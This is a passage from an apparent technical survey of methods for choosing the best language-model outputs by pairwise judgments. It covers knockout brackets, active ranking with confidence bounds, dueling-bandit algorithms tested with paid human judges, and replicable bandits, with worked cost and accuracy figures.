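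Results for mathematical proofs are similar. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), both a knockout and a round-robin selected proofs that were better than the pool average. The round-robin may keep improving beyond 16 proofs.

The chess results also show why the knockout theory applies to one problem at a time. The aspect judges chose the correct output in 87.9 percent of matches between a correct and an incorrect one. With this figure and the initial 57.3 percent of correct outputs, the round-by-round formula predicts 97 percent correct answers after three rounds. Even perfect selection could achieve only 80 percent, because all eight outputs were wrong for a fifth of the problems. Averaging across problems leaves this out of the formula.

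### Using a knockout to score every answer

A bracket can also produce scores for the whole pool. In *Knockout LLM Assessment* (Sandan, Dinh and Niehues, 2025), an AI judge scores both answers in each match, and the higher-scoring one advances. An answer's final score is the average of all the scores it received.

Sandan, Dinh and Niehues used three Llama models as judges, with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. The models judged 1,120 answers to university exam questions and 2,100 machine translations, all of which human experts had scored. Across these tests, the correlation between the models' scores and the experts' scores averaged 0.405 when the judge scored each answer on its own and 0.441 with the knockout. Showing the judge each pair in both orders raised the knockout's average to 0.475 but doubled the number of judgments.

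For translations, however, the largest judge did better without the knockout, with a correlation of 0.397 compared with 0.268. Sandan and colleagues suggest that translations are easy for a strong model to score, so showing it a second translation only interferes with its scoring.

They also checked whether answers that played more matches received more accurate scores. For exam answers, the correlation was 0.56 among those that got past the first round and 0.48 among the rest. For translations, it was 0.15 and 0.23. This is weak evidence either way, because the two groups contain different answers, and correlations tend to be lower in a group whose quality varies less.

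### How the draw changes the result

Luck in the draw affects the best output's chance of winning less than one might expect. *Random Knockout Tournaments* (Adler, Cao and colleagues, 2016) studies random draws under the Bradley-Terry model. The best output's chance of winning the tournament is at least its v divided by the sum of all the outputs' v's, where v is e raised to an output's score. In a full bracket of 16, its chance is at most the fourth power of its chance of beating a random opponent.

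In the earlier example, where the best of 16 outputs leads all the others by one point and wins 29 percent of the time, these limits are 15 and 29 percent. Adler and colleagues prove that when all the other outputs are equally good, the best output is least likely to win if each round has only one match. In the example, that format lowers its chance only to 25 percent.

The draw affects the second-best output's chance of reaching the final much more than the best output's chance of winning. In a tournament of four outputs with scores 2, 1, 0 and 0, if the top two can't meet before the final, the best wins 68 percent of the time and the second-best reaches the final 73 percent of the time. If they meet in the first round, those chances fall to 64 and 27 percent.

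Every place in the ranking counts in ArenaRL's training method, so it is a problem if good outputs eliminate one another early. Zhang and colleagues found that this often happened with random brackets, so they seed the bracket. The model first writes one output by always choosing the most likely next word, and an AI judge compares each of the other outputs with it. The results give a provisional order, and the bracket then pairs the strongest with the weakest. For eight outputs, this takes 14 comparisons, half as many as a round-robin. The trained model's win rate was 32.5 percent, compared with 32.9 percent after training with round-robins.

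Anyone who knows in advance how the matches will turn out can often choose the winner by arranging the bracket. As Manurangsi and Suksompong (2022), in *Fixing Knockout Tournaments With Seeds*, explain, this works for any output that beats at least half of the others, provided that each output it loses to also loses to something it beats. Seeding rules can block such a plan. With seeds, even an output that beats all but one of the others may have no bracket in which it wins. But if the results are random and every output has at least a small chance against every other, nearly all of them still have a winning bracket. A project that already has rough scores for its outputs should therefore draw the bracket at random or fix the seeding rule beforehand. (Judges who lie are a separate danger, which the section on Chatbot Arena covers.)

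Guan and Du repeated their knockouts with five random draws per problem. Accuracy ranged from 68.7 to 71.3 percent on the chess problems and from 36.6 to 40.9 percent on HMMT. The draw therefore has little effect on average accuracy over many problems, but it can change the answer to an individual problem.

### When people are the judges

Chen and colleagues measure effort in model calls, so writing an output counts the same as comparing two. With human judges, nearly all the money goes to comparisons. At the Skywork project's prices, the 195 judgments in the example would cost about $20 to $137 for a single prompt. For tasks like those in GDPval, they would take experts more than 195 hours.

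A sensible schedule reduces this bill. More than half of the matches take place in the first round, where a mistake does the least harm because other correct outputs usually remain. The final is only one match, and nothing can repair a mistake there. With 25 percent correct outputs and 70 percent accurate judgments, the round-by-round formula gives:

| Outputs | Judgments per match in each round | Total judgments | Final answer correct |
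|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 in all six rounds | 63 | 79% |
| 8 | 9 in all three rounds | 63 | 79% |
| 16 | 3, 5, 5, 9 | 63 | 85% |
| 16 | 5, 9, 17, 25 | 135 | 95% |

The last schedule reaches 95 percent with 60 fewer judgments than 13 in every match.

The saving also has a basis in theory. Leucci and Liu (2018), in *A Nearly Optimal Algorithm for Approximate Minimum Selection with Unreliable Comparisons*, cite an algorithm from 1994 that finds the best of n items with failure probability q in a number of comparisons proportional to n × log(1/q). For a given q, the number of comparisons per item therefore doesn't grow with the pool. With the same K in every round, it does grow, though slowly, because K must rise with the number of rounds. Leucci and Liu show that accepting any of the k best items takes even fewer comparisons, about (n/k) × log n for most values of k if the failure rate is to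 stay below 1/n. These results assume independent errors and the same minimum accuracy for every pair, even when two items are almost equally good.

Stopping a match as soon as its result is certain saves more judgments. In a match of 13 judgments between a correct and an incorrect output, one output reaches seven wins after just under 10 judgments on average, and stopping there never changes the winner.

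Some matches aren't worth playing. With 13 judgments per match, both finalists in the example are correct 69 percent of the time, and in those cases the final can't affect whether the chosen answer is correct. *Joint Consistency* (2026) describes a knockout that avoids such matches by comparing only outputs with different final answers. This works for exam questions, but not for essays or legal memos, where no two outputs share a final answer.

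Repeating a comparison may also be more useful with human judges. Several people are less likely to make the same mistake than one model asked repeatedly at a low temperature, although they may still share tastes.

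## Active ranking: finding the top group with a stated confidence

A knockout requires a plan for how many judgments to collect for each match, and a good plan depends on how accurate the judges are. Active ranking doesn't require an estimate of the judges' accuracy. The user chooses the size of the top group, k, and an acceptable chance of error, δ, and the algorithm requests judgments until it has enough data to identify the group within that chance of error. If δ is 10 percent and the judgments are independent, the whole top group is correct at least 90 percent of the time.

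*Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) analyzed a simple algorithm of this kind. The algorithm ranks outputs by Borda score, so the correct ranking is clearly defined even when preferences form cycles.

### How the algorithm decides

All n outputs start as undecided. Each round has four steps:

1. The algorithm compares every undecided output once with a random opponent from the whole pool. The result counts only toward the undecided output's share of wins.
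2. It puts a confidence interval around each share. After t rounds, the interval extends α = √(ln(125n × ln(1.12t) / δ) / t) in each direction.
3. It accepts an output if its share is more than 4α above that of the best undecided output outside the current top group. It rejects an output if its share is more than 4α below that of the last one inside.
4. Accepted and rejected outputs leave the undecided set, and each accepted output fills one of the k places. The algorithm stops when no output is undecided.

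Because the opponents are random, each comparison works like a coin toss in which the chance of heads is the output's Borda score, so the algorithm doesn't need to assume anything about how the win rates of different pairs are related.

Testing for a difference after every judgment will eventually produce a false one by chance. To allow for this, the interval is wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every share stays within α of its true Borda score in every round. The threshold is 4α because the two shares being compared can each be off by α, and misidentifying the output at the boundary can add another 2α.

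### Why the gaps enter as squares

Write τ₁ for the highest Borda score, τ₂ for the second highest, and so on. The cost of finding the top k depends on the sum

1/(τ₁ − τₖ₊₁)² + … + 1/(τₖ − τₖ₊₁)² + 1/(τₖ − τₖ₊₁)² + … + 1/(τₖ − τₙ)².

Each output contributes one term to the formula. The gap for an output in the top group is its lead over the best output outside the group, and the gap for any other output is its distance behind the lowest-ranked output in the group. The formula works the same way on both sides of the boundary, so it also applies to a bottom group (see "Finding the worst outputs").

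Heckel and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons the algorithm needs is at most a constant times ln(n/δ) times this sum, apart from a factor that grows extremely slowly as the gaps shrink. They also prove that no algorithm with the same guarantee can do much better on pools where every win probability is between 3/8 and 5/8. There, any such algorithm needs, on average, at least a constant times ln(1/(2δ)) times the sum.

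The gap is squared in the upper bound because averaging reduces error only with the square root of the number of judgments, so halving a gap quadruples the number of judgments needed.

To prove the lower bound, Heckel and colleagues imagine a second pool in which one output's win probabilities are all shifted by its gap, which moves that output to the boundary. A reliable algorithm must distinguish the two pools, which takes ln(1/(2δ)) units of evidence in total, and each judgment provides at most 16 × gap² units.

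With only two outputs, the effect is easy to calculate. The table shows how many judgments a majority vote needs to pick the better output 95 percent of the time, first according to Hoeffding's inequality and then according to the normal approximation, which is more exact:

| Better output wins | Distance from one half | Hoeffding bound | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 150 | 65 |
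| 55% | 0.05 | 600 | 270 |
| 52.5% | 0.025 | 2,400 | 1,080 |
| 51% | 0.01 | 15,000 | 6,800 |

(The paper's own formula for two outputs gives a quarter of the Hoeffding figures. It equates the distance from one half with the difference between the two Borda scores, which is twice as large.)

### The top four of sixteen outputs

Suppose 16 outputs have Borda scores evenly spaced from 0.80 down to 0.20. Finding the top four with 90 percent confidence would take about 370,000 judgments using the interval from the proof.

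That interval is wider than necessary. In a simulation with five outputs, Heckel and colleagues used a much narrower one, and the algorithm still kept its error rate below δ. If the narrower interval also works for 16 outputs, and the measured shares stay close to the true scores, the costs are roughly:

| Output | Borda score | Gap | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.80 | 0.16 | 230 |
| 4th | 0.68 | 0.04 | 3,880 |
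| 5th | 0.64 | 0.04 | 3,880 |
| 6th | 0.60 | 0.08 | 940 |
| 10th | 0.44 | 0.24 | 100 |
| 16th | 0.20 | 0.48 | 20 |
| All 16 | | | 11,400 |

Two thirds of the judgments go to the fourth and fifth outputs. Judging all 16 outputs equally often would take about 62,000 judgments to separate those two, so adaptive allocation saves more than 80 percent. The 11,400 judgments it needs would still cost about $1,100 to $8,000 for a single prompt at the Skywork project's prices.

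Suppose the fifth output scores 0.66 instead of 0.64 and the sixth 0.58 instead of 0.60. This halves the gap at the boundary, so the fourth and fifth outputs need about 15,900 judgments each, and the total rises to 36,000.

Adaptive allocation saves more judgments in larger pools. If neighboring scores differ by about 1/n, finding the top k takes on the order of n² judgments with active ranking and n³ with a fixed design.

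### What a Bradley-Terry assumption saves

Heckel and colleagues prove that assuming the Bradley-Terry model reduces the number of judgments by at most a logarithmic factor, even though the model lets results for some pairs predict results for others. For an algorithm designed only for pools that follow the model, the number of judgments needed is still at least c × ln(1/(2δ)) times the same sum of inverse squared gaps. The constant c is 0.164 if all win probabilities are between 3/8 and 5/8, and 0.07 if they are between 1/4 and 3/4.

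The reason is that two outputs with nearly equal scores have nearly equal chances against every opponent. Knowing the exact formula for those chances doesn't make the difference larger, so each judgment still provides evidence in proportion to the square of the difference. Bradley-Terry pools are no easier than others in this respect, because for any possible set of Borda scores with win probabilities away from 0 and 1, there is a Bradley-Terry pool with the same scores.

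The result depends on judgments being noisy. If win probabilities can range from 5 to 95 percent, c falls to about 0.0009, and the bound no longer rules out methods that need far fewer comparisons. In the extreme case where the better output always wins, a sorting method can find the best output with on the order of n × log n comparisons, while active ranking needs on the order of n² × log n.

Heckel and colleagues also ran simulations with ten outputs, comparing active ranking with two algorithms that rely on Bradley-Terry or similar assumptions. Those two needed fewer judgments than active ranking only when the outcomes of the most lopsided pairs were nearly certain. They often returned the wrong output when some of the win probabilities were replaced with random numbers, but active ranking did not.

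Other assumptions can save many more comparisons. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, describe pools where the better output in any pair wins two thirds of the time. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow this, because if A beats B two thirds of the time and B beats C equally often, A must beat C 80 percent of the time.

In such a pool of 16, neighboring outputs have Borda scores only 0.022 apart, because both have the same chance of beating each of the other 14 outputs. With random opponents, separating the top two takes about 12,800 judgments for each output. Comparing them directly takes at most 54 judgments for 95 percent confidence.

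Chen, Gopi and colleagues (2016), in *Competitive analysis of the top-K ranking problem*, prove a similar result for designs that compare all pairs equally often. When every better output has the same small advantage over every worse one, ranking by total wins can take about n times as many judgments (up to a logarithmic factor) as deciding each pair by majority vote.

### Exact and approximate answers

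The number of judgments needed to find the exact top group grows without limit as the gap at the boundary approaches zero, and with an exact tie the algorithm may never stop. These are also the cases where an exact answer matters least, because the outputs competing for the last place in the group are nearly equal.

Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019) show in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* that when finding the full order, the number of comparisons each output needs depends on the inverse square of its smallest gap to a neighbor, measured by direct comparison. They argue that exact ranking is worthwhile when the winner takes everything, as in an election.

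*Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Heckel, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2018) relaxes the goal by allowing up to h wrong members in the top group. The algorithm only has to separate the top k − h outputs from the bottom n − k − h, and it can divide the 2h outputs in the middle arbitrarily.

When scores are spread fairly evenly, this reduces the cost by a factor of about h. Heckel and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation that looked for the top 35 of 263 proposals, with Borda scores taken from a real survey about New York City. For the 16 evenly spaced outputs, the sums of inverse squared gaps are:

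| Goal | Sum |
|---|---|
| Exact top four | 1,870 |
| Top four with at most one wrong member | 470 |
| Exact order of all 16 | 10,000 |

Allowing one mistake in the top four reduces the number of comparisons needed by three quarters. Finding the exact order takes more than five times as many comparisons as finding the exact top four. Adaptive allocation doesn't reduce the number needed for the exact order, because each of the 16 outputs is equally close to its nearest neighbor.

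The other way is to ignore small differences. Ren and colleagues (2020) accept any group of k outputs in which no member loses to an excluded output by more than a margin ε. If ε is 0.05, for example, each member must win at least 45 percent of the time against every excluded output. The number of judgments is then proportional to n × ln(k/δ) / ε², however close the outputs are. This result assumes a consistent order in which win probabilities grow with distance, but not too abruptly. The Bradley-Terry model meets both conditions.

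### Tests on recorded judgments

Active ranking did poorly when Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used it to rank whole models from recorded judgments. They measured quality as agreement with the pairwise data, where a random order scores 50 percent. Two of the datasets consist of human votes, and the third, UltraFeedback, has AI labels:

| Dataset | Active ranking: judgments used | Quality | Quicksort: judgments used | Quality | Bradley-Terry fit to all judgments: quality |
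|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena, 46 models | 73% | 59.8% | 15% | 61.9% | 62.6% |
| PPE, 19 models | 52% | 57.4% | 30% | 58.4% | 59.8% |
| UltraFeedback, 17 models | 65% | 65.4% | 12% | 74.9% | 75.0% |

Quicksort, a standard sorting method, repeatedly picks one model and divides the others into those that beat it and those that don't. For each comparison, the researchers kept a running measure of the evidence for each model, starting at 1 and updated after every judgment. The comparison ended when either measure reached 20, which limits the chance of declaring the wrong winner to 5 percent.

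Allowing a higher chance of error on nearly tied pairs reduced the share of judgments on LMArena to 10 percent, with a quality of 61.0 percent. Finding the full order is the hardest goal for active ranking, so these results are weaker evidence of how well it finds a top group.

*Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) also reports little benefit from active ranking over counting wins against random opponents, using 8 to 256 comparisons. The two methods estimated Borda scores about equally well, and active ranking left many pairs unresolved. With so few comparisons, the theory's confidence intervals are far too wide to settle anything but the most obvious cases.

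Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, likewise conclude that methods with a stated confidence need far more judgments than small budgets allow. They instead fix the budget and try to minimize how far the chosen group falls short of the true top group in quality. Their method can also use thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, each of which takes half or a third as much of the budget as a comparison. In simulations, it mostly used ratings for the first half of the budget, then switched to comparing outputs near the boundary of the top group.

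### When judgments arrive in batches

Active ranking as described checks its results after every round. The example with 16 outputs would take about 3,880 rounds, and each would have to wait for human judges. But the confidence intervals hold for all rounds at once, so checking less often doesn't lower the stated confidence. If a project checks after 16 judgments per undecided output and then each time that number doubles, it needs nine batches, and no output receives more than about twice the judgments it needs.

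Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity*, show that five batches are enough, for any realistic pool size, to achieve the lowest possible worst-case number of judgments. In each batch, their algorithm allocates the same number of judgments to every remaining output and keeps the outputs with the highest shares of wins. Each batch removes a larger fraction than the one before, which leaves more judgments for each remaining output.

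This worst case assumes that every gap may be as small as the one at the boundary, and the algorithm must be given a lower limit for that gap in advance. Compared with using a single batch, the number of comparisons falls only from about n × log n to about n × log k, each divided by the squared gap. The much larger savings in the example come from unequal gaps, and Agarwal and colleagues left open how many batches are needed to take full advantage of them.

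For approximate answers, the second batch brings most of the benefit. Agarwal, Khanna and Patil (2022), in *PAC Top-k Identification under SST in Limited Rounds*, use the same margin ε but assume only that the higher-ranked output wins at least as reliably when the two are further apart in the ranking. For the top four of 1,000 outputs, leaving out constants, logarithms and repeated judgments of a pair, their results give:

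| Batches | Formula | Pairs to compare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n² | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | the larger of n^(4/3) and nk | 10,000 |
| 3 | nk | 4,000 |

In the two-batch version, the first batch compares every output with a small random sample of the pool to find roughly where the boundary is. The second batch compares only outputs near it. Adding more batches cannot reduce the number of comparisons below the order of nk. *Sorted Top-k in Rounds* (2019) found a similar drop for error-free comparisons, from n² with one batch to about n√k + n^(4/3) with two.

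With small budgets, using few batches can increase the loss considerably. In simulations by Goldberger and Rudi, splitting the budget into 32 batches increased the loss by 5 to 8 percent compared with choosing one judgment at a time, while using four batches increased it by 31 to 145 percent.

### Where fresh judgments come from

Like the knockout bound, all these guarantees assume fresh, independent judgments. When the items are whole models, the same judge can provide a fresh comparison on a new prompt, but when they are outputs for a single prompt, a fresh comparison requires a new judge.

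In the example, the fourth output's 3,880 judgments are spread over 15 opponents, or about 260 per pair. Its pair with the fifth output gets about 520, because both outputs remain undecided until the end. If each judge may answer only once per pair, the project needs more than 500 judges. The Skywork project had fewer than 20 annotators. With 19 independent judges, the majority picks the better output 81 percent of the time if that output wins 60 percent of judgments, and 67 percent of the time if it wins 55 percent.

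Asking the same people again doesn't solve the problem if they remember their answers. The algorithm would count each repeated answer as new evidence and narrow its intervals, so it could stop early with a wrong group and still report 90 percent confidence. Adding more judges would fix this, but it wouldn't correct errors that all the judges share (see "Errors that judges share").

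## Dueling bandits tried on paid human judges

A project that pays human judges usually has a fixed budget, which may run out long before active ranking reaches its stated confidence. A dueling bandit algorithm can stop at any point and return the option that looks best so far. In *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits*, Yan, Luo and colleagues (2022) looked for one that could find the best answer to each of 50 search questions, using paid online workers as judges. They first simulated three published algorithms on a pool with a clear best item. All three usually failed to find it within 1,000 judgments, while a simple pruning rule found it about half the time.

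### How Double Thompson Sampling chooses a pair

One of the three was Double Thompson Sampling, which Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, designed to find Copeland winners. The algorithm counts the wins on each side of every pair. For each comparison, it chooses a champion and a challenger:

1. It puts a confidence interval around every win probability. It then counts how many opponents each output might still beat, and keeps only the outputs with the highest count.
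2. For every pair, it draws a random win probability that fits the results so far. The champion is the remaining output that beats the most opponents in this draw.
3. It makes a fresh draw of each output's chance of beating the champion. The output with the highest value becomes the challenger. The algorithm skips outputs that almost certainly beat the champion, since another win would teach it little.
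4. The judge compares the two, and the algorithm updates its counts.

For a pair with w wins and l losses, the draws come from a beta distribution with parameters w + 1 and l + 1. After three wins and one loss, 81 percent of the draws favor the leading output. After 30 wins and 10 losses, 99.9 percent do. The algorithm therefore keeps testing uncertain pairs and tests settled ones less and less.

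The champion also takes part in step 3, with its value fixed at one half. If every other draw falls below one half, the algorithm compares the champion with itself.

### Low regret or the right winner

Comparing an output with itself gives no information, but it minimizes regret when that output is the Condorcet winner. The regret of a comparison is commonly defined as the average of the two options' gaps to that winner. If the winner beats B 60 percent of the time and C 90 percent of the time, their gaps are 0.1 and 0.4. Comparing B with C then has a regret of (0.1 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.25, comparing the winner with B has a regret of 0.05, and comparing the winner with itself has a regret of zero.

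Low regret matters when the judges are a service's own users. A project that pays its judges instead needs to identify the best output within its budget. Comparing two poor outputs costs it no more than comparing two good ones, and comparing the winner with itself wastes a judgment.

Wu and Liu prove that, when no two options are exactly tied, the regret of Double Thompson Sampling grows no faster than K² × log T for K options and T comparisons. With a Condorcet winner and a further condition on ties, the bound improves to K × log T + K² × log log T. These bounds limit regret over a long run, but they don't give the probability that the algorithm names the best option after 1,000 comparisons. Wu and Liu tested the algorithm on win rates between web-search ranking methods, using five options and a million comparisons per run, enough to compare every pair 100,000 times.

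### Three requirements for human judges

Yan and colleagues set three requirements for an algorithm that works with paid judges:

- **Near-linear growth.** The number of judgments should grow in proportion to the size of the pool, apart from a logarithmic factor.
- **Tolerance of ties.** The algorithm must cope with pairs that are equally good or nearly so.
- **Few judgments.** The total must be affordable, and so must the number for any one pair, because each repeat needs a new judge.

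Most published algorithms fail at least one of these. Some repeat a pair until one side is clearly ahead. A single close pair could then take hundreds or thousands of judgments, as Yan (2022) notes in *Offline Evaluation via Human Preference Judgments*, a thesis that extends the paper.

Besides Double Thompson Sampling, Yan and colleagues chose two algorithms that seemed practical even though their theoretical assumptions might not hold. MergeDTS splits the pool into small groups and compares items only within a group. It pairs each champion with the opponent that the champion seems most likely to beat, so that weak items drop out quickly, and merges the groups as they shrink. Round-Efficient Dueling Bandits, designed with sports tournaments in mind, pairs items at random in each round and drops those whose estimated strength is clearly below the leader's.

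### The pruning heuristic

The fourth candidate came from a 2021 paper on search evaluation by Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker. Clarke is also one of Yan's co-authors. The method has no theoretical guarantee and works as follows:

1. Pair every item with seven random others, and get one judgment for each pair.
2. Keep the items that won more than half of their comparisons.
3. Repeat both steps until nine or fewer items remain.
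4. Compare every remaining pair once, and return the item with the highest share of wins, or all the items that tie for it.

With 100 items, the first round takes 350 judgments. Each round removes about half the pool, so the next rounds take about 175, 88 and 44. The final takes at most 36, for a total of roughly 680.

### The simulation

In the simulation, Yan and colleagues used a formula instead of human judges. Each pool had 100 items, and each method could use up to 1,000 judgments. They ran every method 1,000 times on each of two artificial cases. In the first, the items have a strict order, and the better item in any pair wins 75 percent of the time. In the second, two equally good items each beat the other 98 items 75 percent of the time, and every other comparison has even odds.

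The thesis added further methods, including a knockout with 10 judgments per match. It also added PARWiS, which repeatedly compares the current leader with the item most likely to displace it. The table shows the number of successful runs out of 1,000. The last two columns are for the strict order:

| Method | Strict order: best item found | Many ties: at least one of the two found | Judgments | Most judgments on one pair |
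|---|---|---|---|---|
| MergeDTS | 108 | 639 | 1,000 | 31–93 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | 124 | 717 | 1,000 | 4–24 |
| Round-Efficient | 141 | 769 | 1,000 | 2–5 |
| Pruning heuristic | 502 | 760 | 599–759 | 2–5 |
| Pruning heuristic, final played twice | 510 | 814 | 624–781 | 3–6 |
| Active ranking | 175 | 950 | 1,000 | 3–11 |
| PARWiS | 537 | 973 | 1,000 | 17–68 |
| Knockout | 715 | 905 | 990 | 10 |

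The methods in the original paper were much closer in the case with many ties. The strict order was the harder case, though Yan and colleagues had expected it to be easier. It was harder because neighboring items have almost the same Borda score (0.750 for the best and 0.745 for the second-best), as in the two-thirds pool in the previous section. With many ties, the two best items lead all the others by 0.25.

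The knockout does well in the strict order because it compares items directly. With 10 judgments per match and random tie-breaking, the best item wins a match 95 percent of the time and the whole tournament 71 percent of the time, as in the simulation. With seven judgments per match, the knockout would use 693 judgments, about as many as the pruning heuristic, and find the best item 61 percent of the time.

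The heuristic's 502 successes are also less impressive than they look, because a run counted as a success if the best item was anywhere among those returned, and 497 of the 1,000 runs returned two or more items. The knockout always returns one. Playing the final twice reduced the number of tied runs to 290 but found the best item in only eight more runs.

The heuristic's main weakness is its pruning. An item that wins 75 percent of its comparisons has a 93 percent chance of surviving a round with seven opponents, and about a 75 percent chance of surviving four such rounds. A second final can't bring back an item that an earlier round removed.

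In the paper, Yan and colleagues concluded that only the pruning heuristic met their requirements. After running the additional simulations, Yan also judged the knockout suitable but ruled out PARWiS because it needed too many judges for a single pair.

### Was the test fair to the bandits?

The simulation gives a fair idea of what a project can expect from 1,000 judgments, but it is a poor test of the algorithms in the setting they were built for. The code for Double Thompson Sampling and MergeDTS was written for runs of around 10 million comparisons, and it reported regret instead of a winner. Yan changed it to return the item that looked best after 1,000. MergeDTS is meant for large-scale tests on live users, and in *Optimizing Ranking Systems Online as Bandits* (2021) it did better than the leading alternatives in most experiments of that kind.

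With 100 items, 1,000 judgments leave at least 80 percent of the pairs uncompared. For each of those pairs, the draw in Double Thompson Sampling is equally likely to favor either item. Suppose the best item has met 20 opponents once each. These results raise the number of opponents it beats in a draw by an average of 2.5, but chance moves that number by about 5 in either direction, so the choice of champion is mostly luck at this stage.

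The confidence intervals don't help much either. After 1,000 judgments, with the setting Wu and Liu used in their own tests, an item would have to lose 15 times in a row to the same opponent before the algorithm could rule out that it is the better of the two.

Some of the assumptions also failed. The guarantee for MergeDTS requires that at most a third of the items are unable to beat any other item, but in the case with many ties, 98 of the 100 items can't beat any other. Yan tried other parameter settings for the bandit algorithms without success.

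Neither case closely resembles a typical pool of model outputs. In a Bradley-Terry pool, a very good output beats a very bad one almost every time, which makes weak outputs easier to discard than in the strict order. The ranking of the methods could therefore change on real data. The human experiment doesn't show whether it would, because it used only the pruning heuristic.

### What the paid judges decided

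The 50 questions came from the 2021 Deep Learning Track of TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems. The items were text passages that search systems had retrieved, not answers written by a language model. TREC's assessors had already graded the passages for relevance, and Yan and colleagues used only relevant ones. The pools had 5 to 130 passages, with a median of 15.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, chose the better passage in each pair and could not declare a tie. Each task contained ten real pairs and three test pairs in which one passage was off topic. Yan and colleagues discarded the work of anyone who got less than 75 percent of the test pairs right. The experiment produced 10,697 usable judgments for $3,830, or just under 36 cents each, including platform fees and discarded work.

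The heuristic used 9,713 of these judgments, about six per passage. For a pool of 130, it needs roughly 900 judgments, while a single round-robin would need 8,385.

The remaining 984 judgments went into a second final for every question, with the same passages as the first. The two finals had a best passage in common for only 22 of the 50 questions. Because of ties, each final produced 75 best passages, and only 25 passages were on both lists.

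That overlap is not far above chance. The number of judgments implies that each final had about seven passages. If coin tosses had decided every final, the two lists would have shared roughly 17 passages. Only the finals were repeated, so two complete runs, with new pruning rounds, would probably agree even less often.

The winners may still have been good answers. The finalists had survived the pruning, and many may have been almost equally good. One question was "Who is Jaffe?", and the two passages that judges preferred described different actors of that name.

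Yan and colleagues also used the winners from both finals combined to score 63 search systems by how high each system ranked the best passages. The resulting order of systems had a Kendall correlation above 0.8 with the order based on all the judgments. Some agreement is expected because the two orders share much of their data, but averaging over 50 questions can give a stable result even when many individual winners are uncertain.

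### An accidental check with duplicates

After the experiment, Yan and colleagues found that the collection contained exact copies of some passages. Of the 1,570 passages in the pools, 460 had at least one copy in the same pool. Judges rarely noticed, because only 169 of the 9,713 judgments compared a passage with its copy.

A copy of the winning passage is exactly as good as the winner, so a reliable method should rank it near the top. Among the questions that had a pruning phase, ten had a winner with at least one copy, for a total of 12 copies. Nine of the copies reached the top five, and the other three were eliminated before the final.

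The heuristic therefore lost a quarter of the passages that were as good as the winner, which is also the rate at which pruning should lose the best item in the strict-order simulation. With only 12 copies, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 57 percent. A project could plant copies to measure how often its own design loses good outputs, which would take only a few extra judgments.

### Making two runs agree

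Adaptive designs are especially likely to differ between runs, because one unexpected judgment changes which pairs come next. *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Saha and colleagues, 2026) points out that low-regret algorithms make this worse because they mostly compare nearly equal options, where each result is close to a coin toss.

Their goal is for two runs with the same random seed but fresh judgments to choose the same pair in every round, with a probability of at least 1 − ρ. This is stricter than requiring both runs to name the same winner. It matters most when a project needs the comparisons themselves, as when it uses a dueling bandit to gather training data (see "Choosing response pairs to train on").

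The more efficient of their two algorithms for a fixed set of options works in phases. During a phase, the results don't affect which pairs come next. At the end of each phase, the algorithm rounds each option's share of wins to a grid and drops every option too far behind the leader. Both runs use the same randomly placed grid, so rounding usually removes small differences between them. If one run measures a share of 0.62 and the other 0.63, and the grid lines are 0.1 apart, the rounded values differ only 10 percent of the time.

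Deb and colleagues tested this with an AI judge. The language model Qwen3.8-27B wrote summaries of 30 Wikipedia articles in six styles, which were the options. The same model then judged pairs of summaries while playing a humanities student who likes long ones. With ρ set to 0.25, the researchers simulated 200 pairs of runs, each with 30,000 rounds, by drawing from a bank of stored judgments:

| Method | Pairs of runs with identical comparisons throughout |
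|---|---|
| Phases and rounding | 79.5% |
| Phases only | 29.0% |
| Ordinary bandit, updated after every judgment | 0% |

Despite the last figure, the ordinary bandit also settled on the best style, and its regret then stopped growing, as it did for the other methods. With enough judgments, two runs can produce the same winner from different sequences of comparisons.

Yan's judges gave only one judgment per pair in each final, whereas 30,000 rounds on six options allow 2,000 per pair. At 36 cents each, one such run would cost $10,800. The guarantee also becomes expensive for larger pools, because the bound on regret contains the factor K²/ρ². Nor does agreement between runs show that the winner is right, since a bias in the judge affects both runs in the same way. (Other versions of dueling bandits try to withstand dishonest judges, as the section on Chatbot Arena explains.)

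### Double Thompson Sampling among candidate answers

Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL-EVOLVE*, adapted Double Thompson Sampling to a pool of answers that keeps growing. No people are involved: one language model writes the answers and judges them. After writing an initial set of answers to a problem, the system repeats three steps:

1. It fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the judgments so far, which gives each answer an estimated score and a measure of uncertainty.
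2. It draws a random score for each answer from its range of plausible scores, and pairs the answers with the highest draws. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the system ignores the result if the two verdicts conflict.
3. It shows the model several strong or little-tested answers with their estimated scores, and asks for new ones.

At the end, it returns the answer with the highest estimated score.

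The Bradley-Terry model removes one of the main obstacles in Yan's simulation. The original algorithm estimates each pair separately, so 100 answers require 4,950 estimates. With Bradley-Terry they require only 100, and every judgment also helps predict results between answers that have never been compared. However, the model can't represent cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

On 150 multiple-choice math problems from MathBench, the small model Gemma-3-4b reached 94 percent accuracy, at least 20 percentage points more than with any other method tested. Its accuracy rose from 57 to 90 percent in the first ten cycles. On 99 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the larger Gemma-3-27b reached 37.4 percent, more than 12 points above two other methods that improve answers step by step.

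It is unclear how much of this gain comes from choosing pairs well, because none of the main experiments replaced Thompson sampling with random pairing. Karlekar and colleagues also tested a version that used the same kind of comparison to choose among independent answers, without writing improved ones. On MathBench, it did only about as well as taking the most common answer, so the improved answers seem to account for much of the gain.

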